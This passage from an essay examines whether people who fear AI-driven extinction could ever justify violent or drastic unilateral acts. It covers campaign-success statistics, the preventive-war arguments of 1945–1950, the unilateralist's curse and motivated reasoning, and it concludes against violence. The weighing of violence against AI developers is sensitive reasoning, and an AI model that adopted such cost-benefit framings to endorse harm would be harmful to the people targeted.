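Someone who thinks disaster almost certain may reply that a desperate act can hardly make things worse. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a list of 18 reasons violence against AI developers would fail or backfire, argues that things can always get worse. A rise in the risk of extinction from 98 to 99 per cent would mean 80 million more expected deaths among people now living. There may also be outcomes worse than extinction, such as suffering on an enormous scale.

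This is true, but the objection is stronger than the answer suggests, because a risk of 98 per cent can fall by 98 points but rise by only 2. In the earlier example, the act had a 2 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 10 points and a 3 per cent chance of raising it by 10. If the rise is limited to 2 points, D is at least 0.2 − 0.06, or +0.14 of a percentage point. The act would then save an expected 11 million lives or so, where before it would have caused an expected 8 million deaths.

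However, the other numbers should change too. If a catastrophe is 98 per cent likely, it probably has many separate causes, and removing one of them is unlikely to lower the risk by 10 points. Once the chance of a 10-point reduction falls below 0.6 per cent, a backfire that adds the full 2 points makes D negative again. A believer's estimate of 98 per cent is also unlikely to pass the tests in the previous section.

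An act that can hardly make extinction more likely can still make it happen sooner, and if it came a year sooner, everyone alive would lose a year of life. *Rejecting Violence* suggests, for example, that company leaders who feared for their lives might speed up their work in the hope of reaching safety through technological superiority. It also predicts that governments would start making decisions about AI in secret, that companies would shut out independent auditors and silence whistleblowers, and that China would stop dealing with anyone associated with the violence.

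These predictions are plausible guesses. Several of the 18 reasons are versions of the same worry about the movement's reputation, so they aren't 18 separate arguments. The writer asked two AI systems to look for mistakes, but rejected a suggestion from one of them to set out the strongest case for the other side, for fear that someone would quote it out of context. Another reader pointed out that supporters of terrorism were unlikely to come forward with corrections. The list is useful to a believer who has never considered how an act might backfire, but listing possible harms doesn't estimate q, and the same is true of hoped-for benefits and p.

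### What violent and nonviolent campaigns have achieved

Yudkowsky also says statistics show that nonviolent movements are more successful, especially in states with functioning police. The best-known figures come from Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*. They compared 323 campaigns of resistance between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede from a state.

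Stephan and Chenoweth compiled the nonviolent cases from the literature on social movements and asked experts to identify any that were missing. Most of the violent cases came from a database of civil wars that includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated objective within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By this standard, 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent of the violent ones succeeded. When the regime responded with violence, nonviolent campaigns were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully. They also cite the political scientist Max Abrahms, who found that terrorists achieved their policy objectives only 7 per cent of the time.

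Their explanation is that more people will join a nonviolent campaign, that a government loses support when it attacks unarmed people, and that soldiers and officials are more willing to change sides if the opposition is not trying to kill them. But in their data, nonviolent methods had no significant effect on defections from the security forces.

The article grew into a prize-winning book of the same title by Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), which activists and academics have cited ever since. Critics have raised two main objections to the comparison, the first being that failed nonviolent campaigns are easy to overlook. Historians record a civil war whoever wins, but hardly anyone records a protest movement that the police break up in its first week. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged this as the major limitation of their article. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*,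 reports that Fabrice Lehoucq found 13 campaigns missing from the data for South America alone. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

Dworschak reran the book's eight main statistical models. In three of them, the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. In the most comprehensive of the other five, which covered 134 campaigns, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was usually enough to remove the significance. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the result was only just significant to begin with and the model adjusted for the number of participants, even though attracting participants is supposed to be the main reason nonviolence works. Without that adjustment, the result was harder to overturn, but still vulnerable to factors that the model left out.

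The raw gap is harder to explain by missing cases alone. About 106 of the 323 campaigns were mainly nonviolent, so a success rate of 53 per cent means about 56 successes. Lowering that rate to 26 per cent would require roughly 110 unrecorded failures. Alexei Anisin's *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) added nineteenth-century campaigns and overlooked twentieth-century ones, and the nonviolent success rate fell only to 48 per cent.

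The second objection is that movements choose their methods partly according to their prospects. A movement facing a weak government can win with strikes and marches, while one facing a ruthless government may take up arms because nothing else has a chance. *Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule*, an online discussion of the research, illustrates this with an imaginary world in which nonviolent campaigns succeed 55 per cent of the time and violent ones 15 per cent, yet the violent movements might have done no better by staying peaceful. Chenoweth, quoted there, replies that movements know too little about their chances for this selection to matter much, and that the book includes statistical models and four case studies that test the point.

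Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, also say that those models rest on implausible assumptions, that the book misreported some results in favour of its argument, and that reasonable changes to the analysis remove the advantage of nonviolence. Neither Dworschak nor Crabtree and Holbein claim that violence works better.

More recent data in Chenoweth and Shay's *Updating nonviolent campaigns* show that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has declined since 2001. The paper also found that nonviolent campaigns suffer far fewer deaths per head than armed ones. So even if the two methods were equally effective, a believer who chose the peaceful one would achieve the same D with a much smaller H.

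A believer who belongs to a mostly peaceful movement needs to know how a violent fringe would affect it. In Chenoweth and Stephan's data, nonviolent campaigns were no more likely to succeed when an armed group was fighting at the same time. These campaigns also drew fewer participants, and lower participation was associated with a lower chance of success. Omar Wasow, in *Agenda Seeding* (2020), studied protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. Because rain keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics, he used rainfall to isolate the effect of violent protests in 1968. He estimated that these protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps enough to decide that year's presidential election.

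Some evidence, however, suggests that extreme tactics can help a movement's moderates. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports online experiments about imaginary movements. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used extreme tactics, because the moderates then seemed more reasonable. This might not happen after a real attack, when opponents would try to blur the distinction between the groups. One reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* who had reviewed the research on protests was 80 per cent confident that violent protests don't work, but only 40 per cent confident that they backfire. Another reader suspected that researchers are reluctant to publish evidence in favour of violence. On the available evidence, 40 per cent confidence that violent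 protests backfire seems about right.

All these findings are weak evidence about what someone acting alone could achieve. Stephan and Chenoweth left out major social and economic campaigns, including the American civil rights movement, and their violent cases are mostly wars. One armed person trying to change how a government regulates an industry differs in both scale and aim from an insurgency trying to overthrow the government. The figures therefore cannot show that a believer's D is negative. But the believer needs positive evidence that violence would work, and these studies provide very little.

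### The case for preventive war, 1945–1950

After the Second World War, several eminent people argued for threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a nuclear arsenal. One was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, even though he had gone to prison in 1918 over his opposition to the First World War. He expected two hostile powers with atomic bombs to fight eventually, and thought the war might destroy civilisation. From 1945, while only the United States had the bomb, he argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept an international authority with a monopoly on atomic weapons, under threat of war if necessary.

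Russell thought that the Soviet leaders would probably give way. But in a letter of May 1948 he accepted that they might refuse, and that their army might then overrun and ruin western Europe. He wrote that war would be worthwhile even then. He later denied ever having supported a preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted that he had, explaining that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have their bluff called.

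The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who had worked on the atomic bomb, went further. He considered war with the Soviet Union inevitable and thought it better to fight early. According to an obituary in *Life* magazine, he said in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" By then the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb, in August 1949.

Their reasoning made some sense. Suppose a preventive war would have killed 20 million people, and a later war between two nuclear powers would have killed 500 million. The preventive war would have saved lives on balance if it lowered the probability of the later one by more than 4 percentage points. Someone who thought the later war almost certain could easily believe that a preventive war would lower the probability that much. Even someone who put the probability at 20 per cent might have been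 tempted to support a preventive war.

The weakness was the assumption that an attack would work. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed the existing plan for an atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the bombing could kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender or leave its army unable to advance into western Europe, and it predicted that the attack would unite the Soviet people against the United States. To keep its monopoly, the United States would have had to conquer and occupy an enormous country, or bomb it again whenever it came close to building a weapon. Other countries would also have wanted the bomb, and more urgently after seeing a country without it attacked.

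No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is good evidence against von Neumann's claim that war was inevitable. If the probability of nuclear war over the period had been 90 per cent, the world would have had a 10 per cent chance of avoiding it, compared with 80 per cent if the probability had been 20 per cent. But the absence of nuclear war hardly helps to decide between probabilities of 20 per cent and 5 per cent, since it would have been likely either way. A 20 per cent chance of 500 million deaths means 100 million expected deaths, five times the toll assumed for the preventive war.

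The world may also have been lucky. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If he was anywhere near right, waiting was a dangerous gamble that happened to succeed. The weapons still exist, so the danger is not over. And no one can observe how many nuclear wars there would have been if the United States had attacked.

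Whether Russell and von Neumann were right therefore depends mainly on what people could have known at the time. They could have known that a preventive war would kill millions, and the American military's own assessment gave little reason to think it would remove the danger. Von Neumann also gave too little weight to the possibility that two enemies would both have the bomb and never use it. Russell later sought other remedies, and in 1958 he became the first president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

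## Allowing for other people who could have acted

A believer who has tested both the forecast and the act may still have made a mistake that neither test caught. One sign of such a mistake is that other people could have done the same thing and have not. If the act is as valuable as it looks, there must be some reason nobody else has done it, and the reason may be that they correctly judged it a bad idea.

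Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why acts of this kind happen too often even when everyone means well. In one of their examples, any of the twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Each country studies the idea separately. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, which affects the whole world. In effect, the country that rated the scheme most highly makes the decision for everyone, and that country is also the most likely to have overrated it.

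This is the unilateralist's curse. One country's large overestimate is enough to start the scheme, however many others underestimate its value. This can happen even if every country wants what is best for the world and is as likely to underrate the scheme as to overrate it. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. The winner is the bidder who valued the item most, and has often paid too much.

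Some real cases fit the pattern. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England. He reportedly said they "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a harder case. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He assumed that scientists elsewhere were making the same discovery, but he thought it threatened mankind and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. He had come to think that he had overestimated the danger from Germany and underestimated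 the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively, and both errors had made speaking out look better than it was.

### How the chance of a mistake grows

Suppose an act has a true value, positive if it would do good overall and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows this value, but each person who could act estimates it. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall between −1 and +1. Each person acts if their own estimate is above 0.

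Let the true value be −1. A person acts by mistake only if their error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 0.16. Call this probability r. The chance that one person refrains is 1 − r, or 0.84, and if the errors are independent, the chance that all N people refrain is 0.84 multiplied by itself N times. The chance that somebody acts is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^N

The chance that at least one person acts is 58 per cent with five people and 97 per cent with twenty. A harmful act that one person would usually refuse becomes almost certain with twenty, even though each person is as careful as before. On average, the most optimistic of the twenty overrates an act by about 1.9, so an act worth −1 typically looks to that person like one worth +0.9.

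People can correct for this by requiring a higher estimate before they act. If each of the twenty acts only if their estimate is above about 1.38, the chance that somebody acts by mistake falls back to 16 per cent.

| People able to act | Chance that somebody acts if everyone acts on estimates above 0 | Threshold that brings the chance back to 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.83 |
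| 20 | 97% | 1.38 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1.92 |

The higher threshold rarely prevents an act that is clearly good. If the true value is +1, each of the twenty people has only about a 35 per cent chance of estimating it above 1.38, but the chance that at least one of them does is more than 99.9 per cent. No individual needs to worry much about being too cautious, because nineteen other people might still act.

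A threshold of 1.38 only restores the 16 per cent figure for an act worth −1, and is not the best one for every situation. Bostrom and colleagues also work out the thresholds that give the best average results if the true values of possible acts follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. These are 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. The same method gives about 1.8 for twenty.

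Outside a model, nobody can say that an estimate is 1.38 standard deviations above zero. As a rougher test, a believer can ask whether the act would still seem right if everyone else who had considered it were less enthusiastic. If the case is strong enough to survive that assumption, the curse is little cause for concern, but a believer who was only just persuaded in the first place probably ought to hold back.

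People seem to make this correction only partly. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. These included elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, who responded to imaginary scenarios, and members of the public, who played economic games. Participants often imposed an event on everyone when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes held back from acts that looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger. When only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, the fear of responsibility made them less prone to act too readily. This is somewhat reassuring about drastic acts, but that fear may not restrain a believer who feels more responsible for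 the catastrophe than for the act.

### Shared mistakes and unknown numbers

The calculation assumes that people make their mistakes independently. They often don't, because they read the same books, trust the same experts and talk to one another. If all twenty people made exactly the same error, the chance that somebody acts by mistake would be 16 per cent, the same as for one person. If the correlation between any two people's errors were 0.5, the chance that somebody acts on an estimate above 0 would be about 65 per cent, compared with 97 per cent when errors are independent. A threshold of 1.38 would then reduce the chance to about 9 per cent, so it would be stricter than necessary to keep the chance at 16 per cent.

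When people's judgments are correlated, the unilateralist's curse is weaker, but their agreement is also less reassuring. Twenty members of a close-knit movement who all favour an act may share the same mistake, so consulting all of them may give the believer no more evidence than consulting one. The same is true of twenty people who all reject the act because an admired leader told them to.

Usually the believer doesn't know how many others could act. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, says in its notes that a model can include this uncertainty, along with correlated information, but only by becoming far more complex. Fortunately, the right threshold rises slowly with the number of people. A believer who thinks there are twenty people when there are a hundred will use a threshold of 1.38 instead of 1.92, a much smaller error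 than a fivefold miscount suggests.

The more serious mistake is to count nobody else when there are others, or many others when there are none. Someone who is alone but uses the threshold for twenty people will carry out an act worth +1 only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent if they acted on any estimate above 0. An engineer who is the only person able to open the gate of a failing dam should therefore not use the threshold for twenty. However, believers are more likely to count too few people than too many. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to act only because they considered the idea earlier, decided it was bad and never acquired the means. These people are easy to forget, but their judgement is also evidence about whether the idea is good.

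### What other people's restraint shows

For the believer, learning that others considered the act and declined is much more informative than knowing only that they could act. Suppose that, before anyone studies it, the act is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and that the believer then estimates its value at +1. That estimate is 7.4 times as likely if the act is good as if it is bad, so the believer should be 88 per cent confident that it is good.

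Then the believer learns that someone equally competent made an independent estimate and declined to act. Such a person declines 84 per cent of the time if the act is bad and 16 per cent if it is good, so a refusal is about 5.3 times as likely if the act is bad. The believer's confidence should fall to 58 per cent. A second refusal should reduce it to 21 per cent, and the act would then look more likely to do harm than good.

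Ordinary distrust of an estimate only shrinks D, the act's net effect, whereas other people's refusals can make it negative.

Not every refusal is evidence that the act is bad, though. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will refuse to do anything drastic about it, whether or not it would work. Restraint is stronger evidence when it comes from informed people who share the fear, because they want the catastrophe averted and so probably object to the act itself. Leading figures who warn of extinction from AI, for example, condemned the attack on Altman's home in April 2026. Their condemnation is weaker evidence than a private refusal would be, because some of them might have condemned the attack in public whatever they thought in private. But Yudkowsky also gave detailed reasons for thinking that violence would fail, and a believer can check those.

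Other people who share the fear may be cowardly, or unwilling to go to prison. Suppose half of them would decline even an excellent act for such reasons. Each refusal is then only about 1.6 times as likely if the act is bad as if it is good, and it takes five refusals, instead of two, to bring the believer's confidence below 50 per cent. It would take still more if the people who declined had influenced one another. Silence is weaker evidence than refusal, because most people who have done nothing have never thought about the act. A believer should at least ask some of the others before dismissing their restraint as cowardice.

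*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the game theory of the problem, shows that a rational person could draw a similar inference without hearing from anyone. In its example, scientists who have each made a discovery that could help or harm the public must decide separately whether to publish it. A scientist's choice makes a difference only if nobody else publishes, so each should assume that nobody else will. If the others would publish whenever they thought it wise, their silence means they thought it unwise, and the scientist should stay silent too.

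This reasoning undermines itself if every scientist uses it, because all of them then stay silent whatever they think, and their silence is no longer evidence of anything. People with a favourable impression can avoid this by acting some of the time. Suppose there are fifteen scientists whose impressions are correct 75 per cent of the time, with good and bad papers equally likely and mistakes equally harmful in either direction. If all of them follow their impressions, a harmful paper appears 99 per cent of the time. At the stable solution, each scientist with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of about 15 per cent. A harmful paper then appears about 43 per cent of the time, and a beneficial one fails to appear about 18 per cent of the time.

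Rational people therefore avoid near-certain disaster, but a 43 per cent chance of publishing something harmful is still far too high. If the same fifteen scientists took a majority vote, they would publish a harmful paper less than 2 per cent of the time. It is therefore far better for them to confer than for each to reason separately about the others.

### Deliberating, demanding more, and deferring

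Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by enough to remove the excess action that the curse would otherwise produce. Bostrom and colleagues offer three ways to follow it.

People can share their evidence and reasoning with each other before anyone decides. To do this, they need to know who the others are and be able to speak freely. It may be slow, the information is sometimes dangerous to share, and they may still disagree after hearing the same facts. Many drastic acts also require secrecy, because someone planning a serious crime can't consult widely without being stopped. The believer then loses the most effective way to correct their mistakes, which is a reason to trust the plan less.

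If people can't deliberate together, each can raise their own threshold for acting, as in the worked example. They don't need to communicate, but they do need some idea of how many others could act, how reliable everyone's estimates are, and how often such acts turn out well. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually carry out the full calculation, and they note that the value of a real act can seldom be measured on a single scale. The rougher question of whether one is the most enthusiastic person is easier to use, but also easier to answer dishonestly.

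People can also defer to the group in what they do while keeping their own opinion, or in the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule for choosing who decides removes the curse, even one that leaves the decision to the tallest person, because the decision no longer falls to the most optimistic person by default. If the tallest person decides, a harmful act worth −1 goes ahead 16 per cent of the time, however many people are in the group. A majority vote does better because it also averages out people's errors. With five people, the majority wrongly favours the act about 3 per cent of the time.

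Deference requires a procedure that others will respect. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Often the procedure already exists as law. A private person considering violence doesn't need to organise a vote, because the law specifies who may use force and when. But national law doesn't solve the problem between countries, since the country that most favours an act may permit it.

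When a vote is impossible, the believer can imagine one and act only if the majority would approve. This depends on predicting other people's views honestly, and people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. Even with this bias, imagining a vote helps somewhat, as long as the most optimistic people realise that they are unusual.

It is also hard to decide who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues begin with the people able to carry out the act, who are fairly easy to identify, but recognise that this may leave out the millions it would affect. If two of the three people with the means to act are in favour and almost everyone else is against, a vote among the three hardly justifies going ahead. For a drastic act, it seems right to ask everyone affected, since a believer can't fairly ask only those who would do the harm.

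### Institutions that already correct for the curse

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks societies already manage the problem in most situations where it arises. He gives the example of a researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria but might also have side effects. Many other researchers are looking for such molecules, so the one who comes forward is likely to be an optimist. The researcher should come forward anyway, because a long series of later tests is meant to catch dangerous drugs. Similarly, most entrepreneurs overrate their ideas and any one of them will probably fail, but a market economy works better when many people try.

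The objection is sound, and it also shows why drastic acts are different. The researcher can safely be wrong because other people will check the molecule before any patient takes it. Someone who commits an irreversible act deliberately removes the later checks. Armstrong says the curse needs most attention where society has no protective measures, and he lists three such areas: small risks of extreme harm, badly regulated activities and new technologies. His example of bad regulation is leaded petrol, which appeared in the 1920s, when governments could do little to control pollution. Its designer had no reason to expect anyone else to catch the mistake, so should have taken much more care.

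### Dissenters who were right

The harder objection comes from historical cases. The principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo, who promoted the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun despite the Catholic Church's warnings, should have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues called this implication embarrassing in 2013. The published paper omits Galileo but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access to the history presumably thought that nobody should release it, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against the leak. The paper concedes that the world might not have been better off if people had always followed the principle.

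The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. It lists others who did great good by acting against the people around them, including Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom; Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. The essay argues that people already conform too much, because they fear punishment, feel loyal to their friends and defer to authority, so another rule in favour of conformity would only slow progress. It also argues that anyone who wants to stop an act should explain what specific harm it would do.

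Bostrom and colleagues suggest that dissenters may seem more successful than they were, because people remember Galileo and forget the many who acted alone and achieved nothing or did damage. Neither side has counted the cases. They also offer two explanations for how the curse could be real even if dissent has historically turned out well. First, the curse may have offset a strong bias towards obedience. If that bias still exists, removing the curse alone could make things worse. Second, dissenters may have been lucky. Many in effect bet that science and innovation would turn out well, and winning that bet doesn't prove it was wise. If luck explains their success, that success is no reason to reject the principle, but the obedience explanation suggests following it only where people are now free to dissent.

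The essay's examples are less useful to someone considering a drastic act. Semmelweis asked doctors to wash their hands, which they could have stopped doing if it had not worked. Schindler and Tubman broke unjust laws to rescue people. They disagreed with the Nazis and the slaveholders about who mattered, whereas the curse concerns people who share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. Petrov declined to pass on an alarm that might have led to nuclear war, so he is an example of caution. None of them had to do serious, irreversible harm to innocent people because of a forecast. The essay does say that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, call for particular caution, although it describes altruists acting alone as a minor part of the danger there.

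Ellsberg's case is a better test, because leaking secrets can do irreversible harm. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the relevant voters may include people outside the government, many of whom would have wanted to read the Pentagon Papers. This is reasonable, but it gives a believer some freedom to choose an electorate that will approve. The believer can guard against this by choosing the electorate before guessing how it would vote, and by including the people who would suffer if the act went wrong.

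Conformity can also protect bad institutions. In the 2013 paper's example, mafia bosses might hold their cartel together by deferring to one another when society would be better off if one of them defected. The principle therefore gives no reason to obey colleagues who are doing wrong. It applies to people who want the common good and have informed views about it, and even they should be free to argue. One reader of *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* proposed the motto "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". If people thought alike as well as acting together, the group would have no independent judgements to combine.

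### Blocking a good act

The curse works in the other direction when one person can prevent something. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, and he stays dead. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. If an act is worth +1 but needs the approval of all twenty people, and each approves only if their own estimate is above 0, there is a 97 per cent chance that somebody wrongly blocks it. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, although vetoes often reflect national interests as well as honest mistakes.

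Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applies the point to people who can silence others. It also applies to saboteurs. Someone who wrecks a project may think they are being cautious because they are preventing something risky. But if any of a hundred people could wreck it, the one who does will probably be the one who most overrates its danger.

The duty of conservatism would suffer from the same problem if it required everyone's consent to every important decision, because the most fearful person would always decide the outcome. It can avoid this by applying only to drastic acts. Even for drastic acts, unanimity is a poor rule when delay is also dangerous. If twenty informed people are deciding whether to flood some farms to save a city, a majority vote prevents any one member, timid or reckless, from deciding alone.

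### Developers who build what they fear

The same reasoning applies to people who build a technology they describe as dangerous. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies went on building more powerful systems. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic calls this a calculated bet, on the grounds that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. It accepts that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed more cautiously. Sam Altman reasoned similarly in 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic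 Risk* (Tan 2025) models this argument as a race between two developers. If one developer thinks its own system is 90 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 80 per cent, going first appears to lower the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. This "saviour premium" grows with the severity of the possible catastrophe, so the most fearful developer has the most reason to hurry.

Tan connects the result with the unilateralist's curse, though the original model of the curse assumes that an act has the same value whoever does it, and here the value depends on who acts. The two cases are alike in selecting for misjudgment, since the company that most overrates its own safety compared with its rivals' will be the keenest to go first, and several companies can't all be the safest. Still, the argument has some force, because if a rival really would build the same system, one company's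 restraint removes little of the danger. Yudkowsky gives the same reason for thinking that an attack on one company would be useless. The developer has to show that the rival would go ahead, that its own system would be safer, and that joining the race would not make the rival hurry. Tan's model can't settle whether the rival would go ahead, because it assumes that the race is already under way and that the winner takes nearly everything. Independent experts are better placed than the company to judge whether its system would be safer. Unlike most lone believers, developers know who the others are and can negotiate openly. A company that builds only because others would should therefore seek an agreement under which all of them stop, and should say in advance what terms it would accept.

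## Allowing for one's own motives and company

A company that expects to earn billions by going first has an obvious reason to overrate its own safety. A believer may want to matter, to punish an enemy or to keep the respect of friends, and these motives can be harder to see, even for the believer. In the simple model of the unilateralist's curse, people are as likely to underrate an act as to overrate it. Consulting other people gives less protection when they share a motive for overrating the act. If that motive added 0.5 to everyone's estimate, a majority vote among five people would wrongly favour an act worth −1 about 17 per cent of the time, instead of 3 per cent.

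### The corrupted-hardware argument

Yudkowsky's *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* contains the best-known argument for this kind of self-distrust. It starts with revolutionaries who sincerely believe they are better than the corrupt rulers they want to replace, and who become corrupt themselves once they win, possibly without having planned to. Ancestors who felt righteous while taking power, and then used it for themselves, left more descendants, so people today may have inherited both tendencies. Yudkowsky calls a brain with these tendencies "corrupted hardware". People can't find this fault by introspection, because their distorted judgements feel like facts about the world.

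If he is right, the feeling that a harmful act would serve everyone is weak evidence that it would. Suppose that one in ten people who seize control of an organisation "to save it" improve it. An impartial observer might approve of 90 per cent of the good takeovers and 10 per cent of the bad ones. That observer's approval would raise the probability that a takeover is good from 10 per cent to 50 per cent. The person who would end up in charge might approve of 90 per cent of the good takeovers and 60 per cent of the bad ones, so their approval would raise the probability only to about 14 per cent.

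The discount applies only to the feeling, not to evidence that doesn't depend on the believer's judgement, such as a measurement someone else has checked.

The argument's evolutionary premise has much less support than its practical conclusion. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others, and some experiments fit his theory. In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele told some of their 288 participants that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well on a test. Those participants became more confident that they had done well, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), they and Egon Tripodi found that competitive debaters came to believe more in whichever side the organisers had randomly assigned them.

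These studies show that people talk themselves into useful beliefs, but not that natural selection made them do so, since people could have learned the habit instead. Yudkowsky goes further than Trivers's theory requires by claiming that corruption by power is a specific biological adaptation with its own brain circuits. He concludes that a well-designed AI would no more develop it by itself than it would develop red blood. He gives no direct evidence for the circuits, and evolutionary explanations of behaviour are much easier to invent than to test.

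The practical conclusion depends only on the claim that people judge harmful acts too favourably when they stand to gain from them. It doesn't matter whether this bias comes from evolution, upbringing or a salary. Yudkowsky mentions "historical statistics" in support of the claim but doesn't supply any, so the evidence has to come mainly from psychology.

Yudkowsky also considers the philosopher's standard challenge, in which murdering one innocent person is certain to save five. He replies that a human being can never be that certain, because the certainty would come from an untrustworthy brain, but he admits that this seems like a dodge. People sometimes do have to make such choices, and in every legal system they implicitly accept that punishing the guilty means imprisoning some innocent people.

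A more serious limitation is that his argument concerns acts that benefit the person who commits them. A believer who expects to die or go to prison appears to gain nothing. Such a person may still get fame, revenge or a sense of purpose, but assuming a hidden selfish motive behind every sacrifice would be too convenient. Overconfidence, illness or the influence of friends may better explain these people's mistake.

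### What the experiments support

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants the evidence from a real lawsuit over a road accident. One person in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both guessed how much the judge had awarded, with a cash bonus for accuracy, and then tried to negotiate a settlement. When participants knew their roles before reading the evidence, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only afterwards, the gap was about $7,000 and 6 per cent failed to settle. Most of the bias therefore arose while they were reading the evidence, and the bonus for accuracy didn't remove it.

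People also avoid finding out whether they might hurt someone. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When participants knew that taking the extra dollar would leave a stranger with $1 instead of $5, 74 per cent gave it up. In another version, they could click a button to learn the effect on the stranger for free, and 44 per cent didn't click. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues covering thousands of participants, found that about 40 per cent avoided such information, and that generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid it. A believer who has never asked who would suffer from an act, or how it might backfire, may be avoiding the answer too.

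Motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusion one wants, is harder to isolate. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), by Peter Ditto and colleagues, combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. People rated the same information more highly when it favoured their own political side, with an average correlation of about 0.25 on a scale where 1 would mean politics explained everything. Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased. The finding is solid, but its cause is disputed. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand point out that someone with prior reasons to believe a claim may sensibly be more critical of evidence against it, even without wanting the claim to be true.

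The evidence is mixed for the popular idea that clever people deceive themselves more because they are better at constructing excuses. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of figures about gun control and found that the people best at arithmetic disagreed most along party lines. When Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, they didn't find that skill with numbers increased the bias. A believer's intelligence is therefore no proof of self-deception, though it isn't much protection against it either.

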